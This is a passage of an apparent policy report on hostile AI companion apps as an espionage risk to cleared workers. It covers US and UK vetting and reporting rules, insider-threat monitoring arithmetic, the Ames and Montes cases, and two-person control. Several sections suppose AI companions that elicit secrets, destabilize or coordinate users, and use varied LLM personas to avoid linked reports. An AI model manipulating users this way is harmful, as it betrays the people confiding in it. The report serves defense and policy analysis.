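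People who have told a companion something classified are the hardest to persuade to report it. Ending the career of everyone who reports such a disclosure makes the controller's threat more powerful, but imposing no consequences gives staff less reason to be careful. A sensible compromise is to treat a careless disclosure much more leniently if the employee reports it promptly than if investigators discover it, and to tell staff this before anyone threatens them.

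## Vetting, contact reporting and rules on companion apps

US clearance rules already give staff some credit for reporting their own mistakes. *Security Executive Agent Directive 4* (SEAD 4), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets the standards for granting and keeping a clearance. It requires adjudicators to consider whether an employee reported a problem voluntarily. A separate directive, SEAD 3, lists what cleared staff have to report. Both took effect in June 2017, before chatbots could hold a convincing conversation, so security offices now have to apply rules about people to software.

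### How vetting works

Applicants for a US clearance fill in a long questionnaire, the SF-86, which covers many subjects, including their relatives, jobs, debts and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers and interview people who know the applicant. Adjudicators judge the results under 13 guidelines, which cover subjects such as allegiance, foreign influence, drinking and computer use. They consider how serious and recent any misconduct was, why it happened and whether someone could use it to pressure the applicant. Any remaining doubt counts against the applicant. An agency can approve someone on conditions, such as extra monitoring or counseling.

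Britain varies its checks more by level of access. A Security Check relies mainly on questionnaires and records. For Developed Vetting, which covers people with regular, unsupervised access to top secret material, an officer also interviews the applicant at length about money, family, sexual relationships, drinking and drugs. An attachment to an AI companion could come up in this interview even though the forms have no question about it.

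Both systems are better at examining a person's past than at detecting a new attachment. An applicant can download a companion app after the interview. Continuous vetting may pick up an arrest or an unpaid debt between formal reviews, but court and credit records don't show what someone tells a chatbot.

### AI companions under the guidelines

None of the 13 guidelines mentions AI companions, but several could apply to them.

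| SEAD 4 guideline | How a companion could raise a concern | What would help the user |
|---|---|---|
| B: Foreign influence | A tie to a foreign company or group that might lead the user to help it | Much stronger loyalties at home, or prompt reporting of foreign approaches |
| D: Sexual behavior | Sexual chats that expose the user to blackmail | Behavior that is private, consensual and discreet |
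| E: Personal conduct | Hiding something that would damage the user's reputation | Steps that make the user harder to blackmail |
| I: Psychological conditions | Paranoid or bizarre behavior, or a stay in a psychiatric hospital | A temporary condition that has passed, or successful treatment |
| K and M: Protected information and information technology | Entering protected information into an unauthorized system | An accidental disclosure that the user promptly reported |

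Guidelines K and M fit best because they apply whether the recipient is a person or a machine. Under K, a lack of evidence that anyone hostile obtained the information also counts in the user's favor. A companion's user could easily meet that condition, but it would mean little because investigators can seldom find out who has read a developer's logs.

Guideline I bars adjudicators from holding mental health counseling alone against anyone, but an employee who distrusts that protection might confide in a chatbot instead of a counselor. The employee would then leave a written record on a company's servers and get no professional help.

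In May 2026, the clearance lawyer John Berry wrote in ClearanceJobs that questions about AI use were already coming up in his clients' intelligence community cases. He thought having a companion was not disqualifying in itself, but that relying on one excessively or telling it highly sensitive things could raise doubts about a person's judgment. His main example was a hypothetical employee who gives a chatbot more and more detail about work, believing it all to be unclassified. Berry didn't describe any actual client losing a clearance over a companion, and one lawyer's caseload can't show how common such questions are.

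In the closest published case, the Department of Energy's *PSH-24-0111* (2024), a man began an online romance with someone claiming to be a famous actress. Nobody established who was behind the persona. He sent her more than $3,800 in money and gift cards, using the bank account of a nonprofit on whose board he served. ClearanceJobs reported that the romance led to a fight at home and his arrest for assaulting one of his children. He was allegedly evasive when he reported the arrest because he feared the department would discover the embezzlement. At his hearing, he still wouldn't rule out that he had been talking to the actress.

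The judge denied him access under the guidelines on personal conduct, money and crime. Foreign influence was not among the grounds, so the department did not need to know who or what had been writing to him. But those grounds depended on what he had done, and the judge might have had much less basis for denying access to a man who had only fallen in love and talked about his work.

### The duty to report foreign contacts

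ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* requires cleared staff to report a foreign relationship beforehand or as soon as possible after it begins, rather than wait until their next review. The duty extends to some operators, including cleared staff at nuclear licensees, according to NRC's *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders*. It does not apply to members of Congress or to AI laboratory staff who have neither a clearance nor a sensitive government position.

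Three of the reporting rules in SEAD 3 matter most here. Staff must report any unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence entity, even if it happens only once. They must report a continuing relationship with a known foreign national that involves affection, obligation or intimacy, and any contact with a foreign national in which they exchange personal information. They must also report attempts to obtain classified information from them by elicitation, blackmail or enticement, "regardless of means". (Elicitation means drawing information out of someone through apparently ordinary conversation.)

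The directive defines a foreign national as a "person" who is not a US citizen or national. It doesn't define personal information, and agencies have interpreted the term differently. In *Industrial Security Letter 2021-02* (2021), the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees security at defense contractors, set three conditions for reporting: the employee must know the foreigner's name and nationality, the information must be something the employee would not make public, and the contact must be likely to recur. According to Jones, in *The Exact Reporting Threshold for a Foreign Contact Under SEAD 3*, the State Department does not require a report for an exchange of personal information alone. A contractor might therefore have to report a conversation that a diplomat would not have to report.

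The table applies the three rules to three uncertain cases.

| Case | Relationship with a foreign national | Contact with foreign intelligence | Attempt to obtain secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion owned by a foreign company | Does not fit, because software is not a person | Fits if the user suspects the company of spying | Fits if the companion probes for classified information |
| Persona that may be a human or an AI | Fits only if the user knows of a foreign national behind it | Fits if the user suspects a spy service | Fits, if the user notices the attempt |
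| Domestic app with unknown access to its data | Does not fit | Fits only if the user suspects that a foreign service is involved | Does not fit if someone silently reads the chats |

An engineer who exchanges affectionate messages with a pen pal in Shanghai has to report it, but the relationship rule doesn't apply if she has the same conversations with an AI companion run by a Shanghai company, even though the company may keep every word. The SF-86 question quoted in ClearanceJobs' *Has the Definition of a Reportable Foreign Contact Changed* (2019) is broader, because it also covers bonds of "influence" and "common interests", but it too applies only to contact with foreign nationals.

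DCSA has dealt with a similar problem in cryptocurrency by requiring contractors' staff to report a digital wallet if they know that a foreign exchange hosts it. A rule for companions could likewise depend on who owns or hosts the app, but it would miss users who never checked. Campbell had spent almost no time looking into the developer when she created a companion for her Scientific American article, and the companion asked her that same morning what she did for a living.

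In the second case, the rule works if the persona claims to be foreign, as David Slater's contact did, but works badly if it claims to be from Ohio, since the user then has no foreign national to report. A regulation for contractors partly solves this by requiring reports of attempts to elicit information by "any individual, regardless of nationality", as Jones notes. But "individual" still suggests a human, and a persona could spend months asking about a user's boss and sleep without asking about anything secret. A clearer rule would require staff to report any online contact that repeatedly brings up sensitive work, without having to decide first whether the contact is human.

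The hardest case to cover is the third, in which a domestic developer sells an official's chats to a broker, or a thief copies them. The official has met no foreigner and received no improper request from the app, and he may never learn of the sale or theft. An employer could still ask staff to report any breach they learn of at an app where they have discussed work. It might then hear about the problem before a blackmailer made contact.

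### How many reports it takes to expose a campaign

Even a clear rule depends on people following it. Suppose a hostile service approaches N people, each of whom independently reports the approach with probability r. The chance that nobody reports is (1 − r)^N, so if one report is enough to uncover the whole campaign, the chance of exposure is 1 − (1 − r)^N. The reporting rates below are invented because nobody has measured the rate for AI companions.

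| Number of targets | Exposure if 0.1% report | Exposure if 2% report | Exposure if 20% report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% | 20% |
| 35 | 3% | 51% | More than 99.9% |
| 200 | 18% | 98% | Almost 100% |

A mass campaign can be detected even if very few of its targets report it. If each target has a 2% chance of reporting an approach, an intelligence service that approaches 200 people has only about a 2% chance of escaping notice, compared with 98% if it approaches a single official. Raising the reporting rate therefore matters most against small, careful operations.

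A low reporting rate is realistic. In Brading's *Foreign intel job scams target current, former DOD employees*, an Air Force counterintelligence analyst complained that people ignore suspicious recruiters and forget about them, when reporting even an ignored message would help investigators. Users of a companion app are probably less likely to report it, because they chose it themselves and may see nothing suspicious in friendly questions about their day.

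The formula also holds only if investigators can link a report to the rest of the campaign. The team behind "Sophy" made this easier by sending "cut and paste" messages. A language model could give each of 200 targets a persona with a different name, history and way of writing. Investigators would still have a 98% chance of receiving at least one report, and would receive about four on average, but each might look like an unrelated romance scam. If they could link only one report in ten, the effective reporting rate would drop from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance of exposing the campaign from 98% to 33%. If they could link none, each report would expose only one persona.

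Giving each user a different persona does less to hide an operation when the hostile party owns the app, because all the users' reports would name the same product. A service that works through ordinary messaging accounts would avoid this weakness, though its personas might still share a payment account or server, or ask about the same radar system. SEAD 3 already requires reports of attempted elicitation to include the electronic address, the method of contact and the information sought. Security offices could also ask for the name of the app.

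Someone then has to compare the reports. Cleared facilities sent DCSA nearly 24,000 reports of suspicious contacts in fiscal 2021, and its reviewers found thousands of incidents that probably involved foreign attempts to obtain secrets or compromise an employee, according to HSToday. But government employees report to their own agencies, so evidence of a campaign against both contractors and government employees could be split among several agencies. Even one person's relationship can be hard to follow, as in a case Jones describes, where a contractor had reported a foreign contact to one employer and cooperated with the FBI but had not told his next employer. An appeal board ruled in 2024 that neither step was a substitute for a new report.

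### Whether awareness training works

SEAD 3 requires agencies to explain these duties to new staff and repeat the training every year. ODNI's staff briefing, *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, gives a good reason for this. After several espionage cases, coworkers said they had noticed unusual behavior but did not know how to report it, or to whom. Training can teach them that, but it is less certain to help someone resist a persona he has grown fond of, and Slater's training did not stop him.

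The best experiments on security training concern phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or install harmful software. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. Employees assigned to receive training after a mistake fell for later messages only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who received none. Having recently taken the annual security course made no significant difference. Most people spent less than a minute on the training page, so the results partly reflect their inattention to the training.

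Training had a worse result in an earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022), which followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Employees who saw a training page after clicking on a simulated attack became more likely to fall for later ones, possibly because the page made them feel protected. But employees could report suspicious emails with a button, and enough of them kept doing so for the company to detect new campaigns quickly. An easy way to report may therefore be more useful against a mass campaign than another lesson in spotting deception.

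Neither trial involved a relationship. A phishing email can work with one careless click, but a target who talks to a persona for months has many chances to notice something wrong. He also has more to lose by noticing, because he would have to give up someone he likes and perhaps admit what he had said.

Britain's Think Before You Link campaign addresses a closer problem, fake profiles on professional networks. The government launched it in 2021 to teach officials and others with sensitive knowledge to recognize these profiles, report them and remove them from their contacts. The number of people MI5 says spies have contacted doesn't measure whether the campaign worked, because it depends on how hard spies try and how well MI5 detects their approaches. No public trial appears to have compared people who saw the campaign with similar people who did not.

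Brading also quotes the analyst as saying that the Air Force does not want to punish people for being contacted. Training could make that clear and include examples specific to AI companions, such as an app that asks where its user works, because someone looking only for a foreign stranger would not recognize the danger.

### Rules on apps and devices

Most government rules on AI are about protecting information at work. In March 2026, ISOO (2026), the US office that oversees classified information policy, issued guidance that encourages agencies to use AI while protecting classified and other controlled information. At the Department of Homeland Security, staff may use the department's own chatbot but not ChatGPT, according to ClearanceJobs' *ChatGPT and the Lessons Shaping Government AI Use* (2026). An approved assistant gives employees a safer place to summarize a document, but few would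 use their employer's chatbot to discuss private matters such as an affair.

Exceptions can weaken these rules. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief’s ChatGPT Use Reveals ‘Shadow AI’ Risks* (2026) reported that in summer 2025 the acting director of the US cybersecurity agency, Madhu Gottumukkala, used ChatGPT for work under a temporary exemption from the agency's block. The documents involved were unclassified, but ClearanceJobs quoted a security executive who warned that contracting papers can reveal an agency's vendors, prices and internal processes.

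Governments have also banned particular apps from official devices, as the United States did with TikTok in 2022 and Australia did with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025. These bans protect the data on those devices, but people mostly confide in companions on their own phones. Even if staff leave their phones outside a secure room so that no app can listen to a meeting, they can still describe the meeting to a companion that evening.

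Armed forces have more power over personal phones. In 2018, the Pentagon banned location-tracking features in operational areas, on personal as well as official devices, after a fitness app's public map revealed activity at military bases. A commander could similarly restrict companion apps on deployment, when a message's time and place may reveal troop movements. Such a rule would be much harder to enforce at home, where nobody inspects an official's phone.

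A total ban on companion apps could also make blackmail easier. Like Clayton Lonetree, a secret user could not ask for help without admitting that he had broken a rule. A narrower rule might prohibit apps owned in particular countries and let staff use others, provided they did not discuss work. Fewer people would then have something to hide, but users' logs from the permitted apps could still be stolen.

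The Special Competitive Studies Project's proposed national ban on companion apps from hostile countries would go further than a workplace rule, because it would also protect people without clearances. A hostile owner would lose most of its new users if its app were removed from the main stores. But enforcing the ban would require knowing who owned the app, and a spy service could work through a company registered elsewhere. The ban also wouldn't cover a disguised persona on an ordinary messaging service.

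### What companion laws require of makers

Laws on companion apps were mostly written to protect lonely or suicidal users, especially children. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a companion to disclose that it is an AI if a reasonable user might think it was human. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting signs of self-harm and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human.

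China's rules go further on emotional dependence. A draft from December 2025 proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The rules apply only inside China, so they do not protect Talkie's American users.

Disclosing that a disguised persona is an AI would remove its main deception, but a spy service has no reason to follow a disclosure rule. A hostile companion app could comply fully and lose little, since people can become attached to an AI they know is artificial. Suicide procedures and limits on dependence are more useful against accidental destabilization, because an honest developer that follows them may notice a user in crisis. A hostile developer could display the required notices and keep encouraging the user's suspicions.

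The California and New York laws also do not limit how long a developer may keep an adult's conversations. A short limit would protect users from blackmail better than another reminder that the companion is software, because thieves could not steal conversations that the developer had already deleted. A hostile owner could still ignore the limit and keep a copy.

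## Monitoring behavior and the problem of false alarms

An employer that can't count on staff to report a suspicious AI companion can watch for warning signs on its own. Many organizations that hold secrets run insider threat programs, which gather information about employees from several sources and investigate when something looks wrong.

### What insider threat programs watch

Investigators check finances for debts an employee can't pay and for spending he couldn't afford on his salary. They also check foreign travel, especially trips he did not report. Software on work computers can record which files he opens, what he searches for and how much he prints or copies. Security offices keep records of violations, such as a safe left unlocked, and hear from colleagues about heavy drinking, quarrels or sudden changes in behavior. Most of these signs correspond to some stage of the critical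 path.

Behavior is a stronger warning sign when it differs from the person's own habits. An analyst who opens 300 files in a day may just be doing her job, but the same number would be odd for someone who usually opens 20. Even then, that person may just have a new assignment.

### Continuous vetting in 2026

According to *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting* (Vergun), the US government used to reinvestigate people with top secret clearances every five years and those with secret clearances every ten. Continuous vetting replaces those reviews with automated record checks, information from the person's agency, and investigations after a particular event or a set period. When a check finds something, the system sends an alert and security staff decide what to do. DCSA (2026) announced in February that it was extending Rap Back, an FBI service that reports new entries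 in a person's criminal record, to more contractors' staff.

DCSA had enrolled about four million clearance holders in continuous vetting by December 2024, Defense One (2025) reported. At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). By then 78% of the vetted workforce, which includes people without clearances, was in continuous vetting. The council, which oversees vetting reform, expects to enroll the rest by September 2028. It rated progress on managing risk "Poor" because delays in improving continuous vetting had limited its effectiveness.

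Alerts also have to be investigated, and the number waiting tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in the quarter to June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). ClearanceJobs reported that contractors have pressed DCSA to disclose how long alerts take to resolve. An industry representative quoted in Jamison's *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (2026) said unresolved alerts had kept employees from moving to new positions.

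Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the system works. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined clearance data from seven agencies for the third quarter of fiscal 2024 and found that 86% of the continuous vetting data was inaccurate or incomplete. Two older cases better show what such monitoring can catch.

### Aldrich Ames

Ames spied for Moscow for almost nine years and took few precautions. He carried five to seven pounds of secret cables out of CIA headquarters in plastic bags. He drank at lunch, slept at his desk, and failed to report foreign trips and many of his meetings with Soviet officials. After returning from a posting in Rome in 1989, he paid $540,000 in cash for a house and bought a Jaguar.

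That November, at least one colleague told the CIA about his new wealth. An officer began a financial inquiry, but he had other duties and the work stalled for almost a year, the CIA Inspector General found. Early results showed several large cash transactions, which the agency did not consider particularly significant. In 1991, a thorough background investigation raised more questions about his spending. The polygraph examiners who tested him that year received neither its results nor the financial information, and he passed, as he had in 1986.

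The search sped up in 1991, when the CIA assigned two officers to it full-time and the FBI lent two more. In August 1992, they found that some of Ames's bank deposits matched the dates of his meetings with a Soviet official in 1985. The CIA and FBI had authorized those meetings, so the contact alone had not looked suspicious. An informant from a former Communist intelligence service enabled the FBI to focus on Ames in May 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Informant Credited With Unmasking CIA Spy*. The FBI became certain only in September, when agents found a copy of a note to the Russians in his trash. They arrested him the following February.

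The inspector general thought Ames should have stood out much earlier. Ames had access to every compromised case, his finances had improved without explanation, and his poor work was widely known. Understaffing the financial inquiry appears by itself to have delayed his identification by at least two years. In the early years, nobody had drawn up a full list of the officers with access to the betrayed operations.

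### Ana Montes

Montes left far fewer signs to detect. She spied for Cuba for more than 16 years, most of them as an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) reports that she lived quietly in a modest condominium and memorized secrets instead of taking documents home. Guards searched bags at random, which reinforced her decision to carry nothing out. She also believed the DIA could trace her computer use, so she looked up only subjects she could justify by her job.

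She passed a polygraph. A reinvestigation in 1991 found that she had lied on her job application, but reviewers thought the lie too old to justify action. The next one, completed in 1997, raised no concerns.

In April 1996, a coworker reported Montes. Two months earlier, Cuba had shot down aircraft belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group. The coworker suspected that Cuban intelligence had used a visit by retired American officers to influence public opinion about the incident, and that Montes was involved. She had arranged a meeting between the visitors and US officials for the day before the attack, and the coworker had heard that she left a crisis team early after an upsetting phone call. A DIA investigator interviewed her in November. Other witnesses confirmed her account of the meeting, and the investigator could not substantiate the allegations.

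By 1998, the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent who it thought probably worked for the CIA. One important clue was a trip to the US naval base at Guantanamo Bay, but the military had routinely destroyed some of the relevant flight records after six months. The published review withholds most of the account of how investigators identified Montes, though one defense official told the reviewers that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky." In a later memoir, the DIA investigator who had interviewed her wrote that he recognized her name in 2000 while checking who had traveled to the base. If so, the coworker's report did help, but four years late and only because the same man happened to be searching.

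### What a companion on a private phone would hide

Both spies had human handlers, and dealing with those handlers created evidence. The last column of the table is an inference about a companion that collects information through conversation.

| Trace | Ames | Montes | AI companion on a private phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Met Soviet officials and filed incomplete reports | Met handlers every two or three weeks, usually in restaurants | Removed |
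| Money | Large deposits and a house bought for cash | No sign of large payments | Removed, unless the controller pays the user |
| Travel | Unreported foreign trips | Secret trips to Cuba | Removed |
| Devices | Computer disks left at drop sites | Special communications procedures | Mostly removed, since the user needs only an ordinary phone |
| Documents | Carried out in bags | Memorized instead | Removed if the user describes what he remembers |
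| Office computer use | Had access to files he did not need | Kept to subjects her job could explain | Remains if he looks things up for the companion |

Montes avoided leaving evidence of payments and stolen documents. An AI companion could also eliminate the restaurant meetings and the travel. It would record every conversation in detail, but on a server that the hostile party might control. An employer might find the app on someone's phone, but its presence would not distinguish a target from an ordinary user.

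An AI companion can't protect an operation from informants inside the hostile service. An informant who named the app could expose all its targets at once, while one who named a human handler may expose only a few.

The signs visible at work depend on what the companion's controller wants. A user who unwittingly discloses information may show none, because he can sleep well, do his job and chat about it with the companion every evening. Someone whom a companion is destabilizing may arrive exhausted, withdraw from colleagues or develop a belief that no evidence changes. Someone threatened with blackmail may seem anxious and then start opening files unrelated to his work.

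Exhaustion and withdrawal can have ordinary causes, such as a new baby or grief. A new fixed belief is more worrying if it concerns a colleague or the equipment the person operates, although the belief may turn out to be true. Unusual file access is the easiest sign to check, because software records it and a manager can ask the person the reason. But by the time it appears, the person may already have seen the information a blackmailer wants.

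### Ten real cases among a million employees

Suppose an organization employs one million people, ten of whom are real cases. Its monitoring system detects 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The system would catch nine of the ten, but it would also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one in 1,100 flagged people would be a real case.

These rates are invented, and nobody has shown that an insider threat test can do as well, but the number of alerts is realistic. In the last quarter of 2025, continuous vetting produced about 1.13 new actionable alerts for every 100 people enrolled, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*. For a million people, that would be about 11,300 alerts in three months. Most are not errors, because the arrest or debt may be real and may matter in itself, but very few are likely to involve a spy.

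The organization would have fewer false alarms if it acted only when a second, equally accurate indicator flagged the same person. If the two indicators are independent among innocent people, the second would flag only 1% of those flagged by the first.

| What the organization requires | Real cases flagged, on average | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
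| One indicator | 9 | About 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Two independent indicators | 8.1 | About 100 | 7.5% |
| Three independent indicators | 7.3 | About 1 | 88% |
| Two indicators that often occur together | 8.1 | About 3,000 | 0.3% |

The last row assumes that 30% of the innocent people flagged by the first indicator also show the second. Such overlap is likely among the signs of an AI companion's influence. A divorce, for example, can make someone sleep badly, withdraw and seem anxious, so seeing all three signs may be little more informative than seeing one. A useful second indicator, such as repeated access to files the person does not need, should have a different cause.

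Requiring more indicators also means missing more real cases, and in the third row that means almost three of the ten. Flagging anyone who shows either of two independent indicators would miss almost no real cases but would put about 19,900 innocent people under suspicion.

Knowing that a secret has leaked helps a great deal, because investigators can limit their search to the people who knew it. Suppose 200 people knew the secret and one of them is a spy. The same single test would flag an average of 0.9 spies and two innocent people, so almost a third of its alerts would be correct. The searches for Ames and Montes both began with evidence that somebody was spying. When an official confides in an app, his employer may never learn that anything has leaked, and would then have to search the whole workforce.

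### Coworkers' suspicions and false accusations

Coworkers were right about both Ames and Montes, though sometimes for weak reasons. Before Montes joined the DIA, an official suggested that she was disloyal because she opposed US policy on Nicaragua. She later answered, correctly, that citizens had a right to disagree with their government, and many loyal Americans also opposed the policy. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General also mentions a warning from someone who, the DIA concluded, "simply did not care for Montes".

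These cases make coworkers look more accurate than they probably are, because both reviews started with a known spy. Even an accurate report can be hard to interpret. Some managers said Ames's drinking had not stood out, since others in the agency drank more. Medical experts told the CIA Inspector General that alcohol might play some part in a decision to spy, but drinking is too common to be a useful indicator on its own.

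A mistaken suspicion can also protect the real spy. While looking for the spy who turned out to be Robert Hanssen, the FBI concentrated on Brian Kelley, an innocent CIA officer. Kelley spent more than a year on leave while Hanssen went on working at the FBI. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the bureau had "lost a measure of objectivity" and given too little thought to other possibilities.

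Overzealous searches can damage later ones too. James Angleton, who ran CIA counterintelligence until 1974, pursued suspected traitors so aggressively that he harmed the careers of loyal officers. Twenty years later, the inspector general thought CIA counterintelligence had still not recovered its legitimacy, although he also said people used Angleton's name as an excuse to play down the importance of counterintelligence.

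An alert can harm an employee even if nobody accuses him of spying. If DCSA suspends a contractor employee's eligibility, the company must immediately cut off his access to classified information. Jones points out in *When Continuous Vetting Flags Your Cleared Employee* that the rule does not address his pay or job. An employer with no unclassified work for him might therefore let him go before anyone has resolved the alert.

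### Monitoring private AI conversations

The best evidence about a companion is in its conversations with the user, so an employer might want to scan them. US agencies can usually monitor their own computers if they warn staff. Agencies have less freedom to search personal phones, because the Fourth Amendment protects government employees from unreasonable searches by their employer. Investigators would ordinarily need a warrant or the user's consent to read private chats.

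Agencies already make consent to financial record checks a condition of a clearance, and one might try to do the same for conversations with AI companions. However, ODNI's 2016 rules on social media let background investigators read public posts but forbid them to ask for passwords or access to private accounts. Conversations with a companion are usually more intimate than what people put on social media, so it would be odd to protect them less. In the European Union, employers can rarely rely on consent, because an employee may not feel free to refuse.

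Scanning would also produce many alerts. If a million employees each had 20 conversations a year, and one in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, as in the study by Sharma and colleagues, a perfectly accurate scanner would flag about 67,000 conversations a year. Almost all would come from people who needed help or were having a bad week.

The employer would then hold a record of its staff's debts, affairs and fears. This database would contain only people worth targeting, unlike a companion company's logs, which mix a few officials with millions of other users. Governments have lost such records before. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on about 21.5 million people. An insider can also take them. Montes used privacy law to obtain her own security file in 1992, then photographed the investigators' reports for the Cubans.

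People who expect monitoring change their behavior. Montes avoided searches she couldn't explain, which limited what she could steal but also kept her hidden. A careful spy whose agency scanned his chats could buy a second phone. An exhausted operator who had done nothing wrong might stop telling anyone about his distress, including the chatbot that might have urged him to see a doctor. A safety program most needs to hear from people like him, but no study has measured how many would react this way.

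A narrower policy would leave private conversations alone until other evidence pointed to a particular person. If an employee was losing sleep, a manager would be justified in asking whether he was all right. If a secret had leaked, and the employee had repeatedly opened files about it that he didn't need, investigators would have grounds to ask a court for his messages.

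## Two-person control, reliability programs and staff support

Some defenses can prevent harm even if nobody has noticed that a companion is manipulating an employee. The best known is two-person control, which requires two authorized people to act together to carry out a sensitive action, so manipulating only one of them is not enough.

### What the second person has to know

In American missile silos, a launch requires two keys, set too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed (*Two-man rule*, The President and the Bomb). The same principle covers maintenance. The Air Force uses it to stop anyone acting alone from making a mistake with a nuclear weapon or critical component, or from deliberately misusing one (*USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, The President and the Bomb).

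In that 2013 instruction, the U.S. Air Force required each team member to know the safety requirements of the task and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly. Both members also had to belong to a reliability program, which continually reviews the health and conduct of people in the most dangerous jobs. A violation occurred whenever someone alone in a "no-lone zone" had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if they never touched it.

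The instruction made an exception for emergencies that immediately threatened people or a weapon's security. This leaves a small opening for manipulation, because an operator whose AI companion has convinced him that his colleagues are saboteurs might believe he is in an emergency.

The U.S. Air Force (2020) rules that replaced the 2013 instruction also require units with critical components to divide the handling and knowledge of them among different people. Top secret cryptographic keys, which unlock coded messages, get similar protection. Two authorized people handle the keys together, and the safe has two locks, with no one person knowing both combinations. The US military tightened these rules after the arrest of John Walker, who had sold keys to Moscow and recruited a friend with access to more.

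Compartmented access protects against disclosure better than two-person control, which cannot stop an engineer from describing her work to an AI companion at home. Compartmenting limits what she can reveal, because she knows only what her job requires. But if engineers from several compartments confide in the same app, its controller can combine what they disclose.

Two-person control has also failed without any enemy involved. In August 2007, crews at an Air Force base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles carrying nuclear warheads onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several people should have checked the missiles, but nobody noticed the warheads for about 36 hours. Adding more people to check does little good if each assumes that someone else has already done it.

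In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot waited until the captain left the cockpit, then locked him out and flew the airliner into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard. European regulators then recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times. When a pilot stepped out, the second person was often a flight attendant, who could open the door or call for help but might not recognize a dangerous control setting. That arrangement would not have met the Air Force's standard for a two-person team.

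### The independence calculation

Suppose each of two operators has a probability p of being compromised, meaning that manipulation has made them ready to carry out a harmful action. If the operators are independent, the chance that both are compromised is p². If p were 1%, a figure invented for illustration, both operators would be compromised in one pair out of 10,000.

If the two compromises are not independent, the chance that both operators are compromised is p × q, where q is the chance that the second is compromised given that the first is. The table shows how quickly the protection disappears as q rises.

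| Chance that the second is compromised if the first is (q) | Chance that both are compromised | Compromised pairs among 10,000, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.01% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 50 |
| 100% | 1% | 100 |

In the last row, the second operator adds no protection. A third who relied on the same source would add none either, although three independent operators would reduce the risk to one in a million.

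How close q comes to 100% depends on what the two people share. Even if both use the same AI companion at home, manipulation that works on someone who is grieving or angry at his employer may fail on a partner who is content. A shared AI adviser at work is more dangerous. If it tells both operators that a valve is safe to open, and neither has another way to check, two sensible people could make the same mistake. An ordinary software error could cause this as well as an attack.

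A shared companion could also coordinate its users. Two people misled by different companions will probably want different things and may never act on the same day, so the p² figure overstates the danger from two unconnected people. A controller with influence over two users could steer them toward the same action at the same time, which would remove much of the difficulty of getting them to cooperate.

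The second operator can let a harmful action through without being compromised if he approves things without looking. If he is independent but fails to check properly one time in five, the chance of a harmful action getting through rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 480. In many workplaces, careless approval may be a bigger problem than a second manipulated employee.

People who work together also pick up the same habits. In 2014, the Air Force found that dozens of missile launch officers at a base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or had known about the cheating and not reported it. They had all passed the same screening, and they were poor checks on one another in this case.

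To keep the two operators' judgments independent, an employer could have the second operator read the instruments or written procedure and reach a conclusion before hearing the first operator's view or consulting an AI adviser. Using two AI products may not be enough, because differently named products can run on the same model. The employer can decide which AI tools staff consult in the control room, although it can't choose their companions. No study has measured how much these measures would reduce the risk from a companion.

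Two-person control is also expensive, since it doubles the staff needed for a task. It makes the most sense for a few actions that could cause great harm and are hard to undo, such as arming a weapon.

### The nuclear reliability programs

The US military and the Energy Department both run reliability programs for people who work with nuclear weapons or the materials for them. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) sets the main rules for the military program, and the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) adds requirements. The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2004), since amended several times, covers civilian weapons workers.

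| | Air Force version of the military program | Energy Department program |
|---|---|---|
| Health review | Medical staff review records and report conditions that may affect reliability | A medical assessment and an interview with a psychologist every year, with a psychological test at entry and every third year |
| Observation | Frequent observation by the official who certified the person, with reports from peers | A formal review by the supervisor every year, with reports from coworkers |
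| Drug and alcohol testing | A yearly drug test for military members | Random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year |
| Temporary removal | Suspension, which does not have to lead to loss of certification | Removal from the duties, which is not in itself a reason to cut pay |

The level of certification people need depends on their access to the weapons and knowledge of how they work. A missile crew member needs the strictest level, while a cook at the same base needs none. Staff in some nuclear command posts also face random polygraphs, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025). Before adding a position to the Energy Department's program, managers must consider whether physical barriers or other controls could make the job less dangerous instead.

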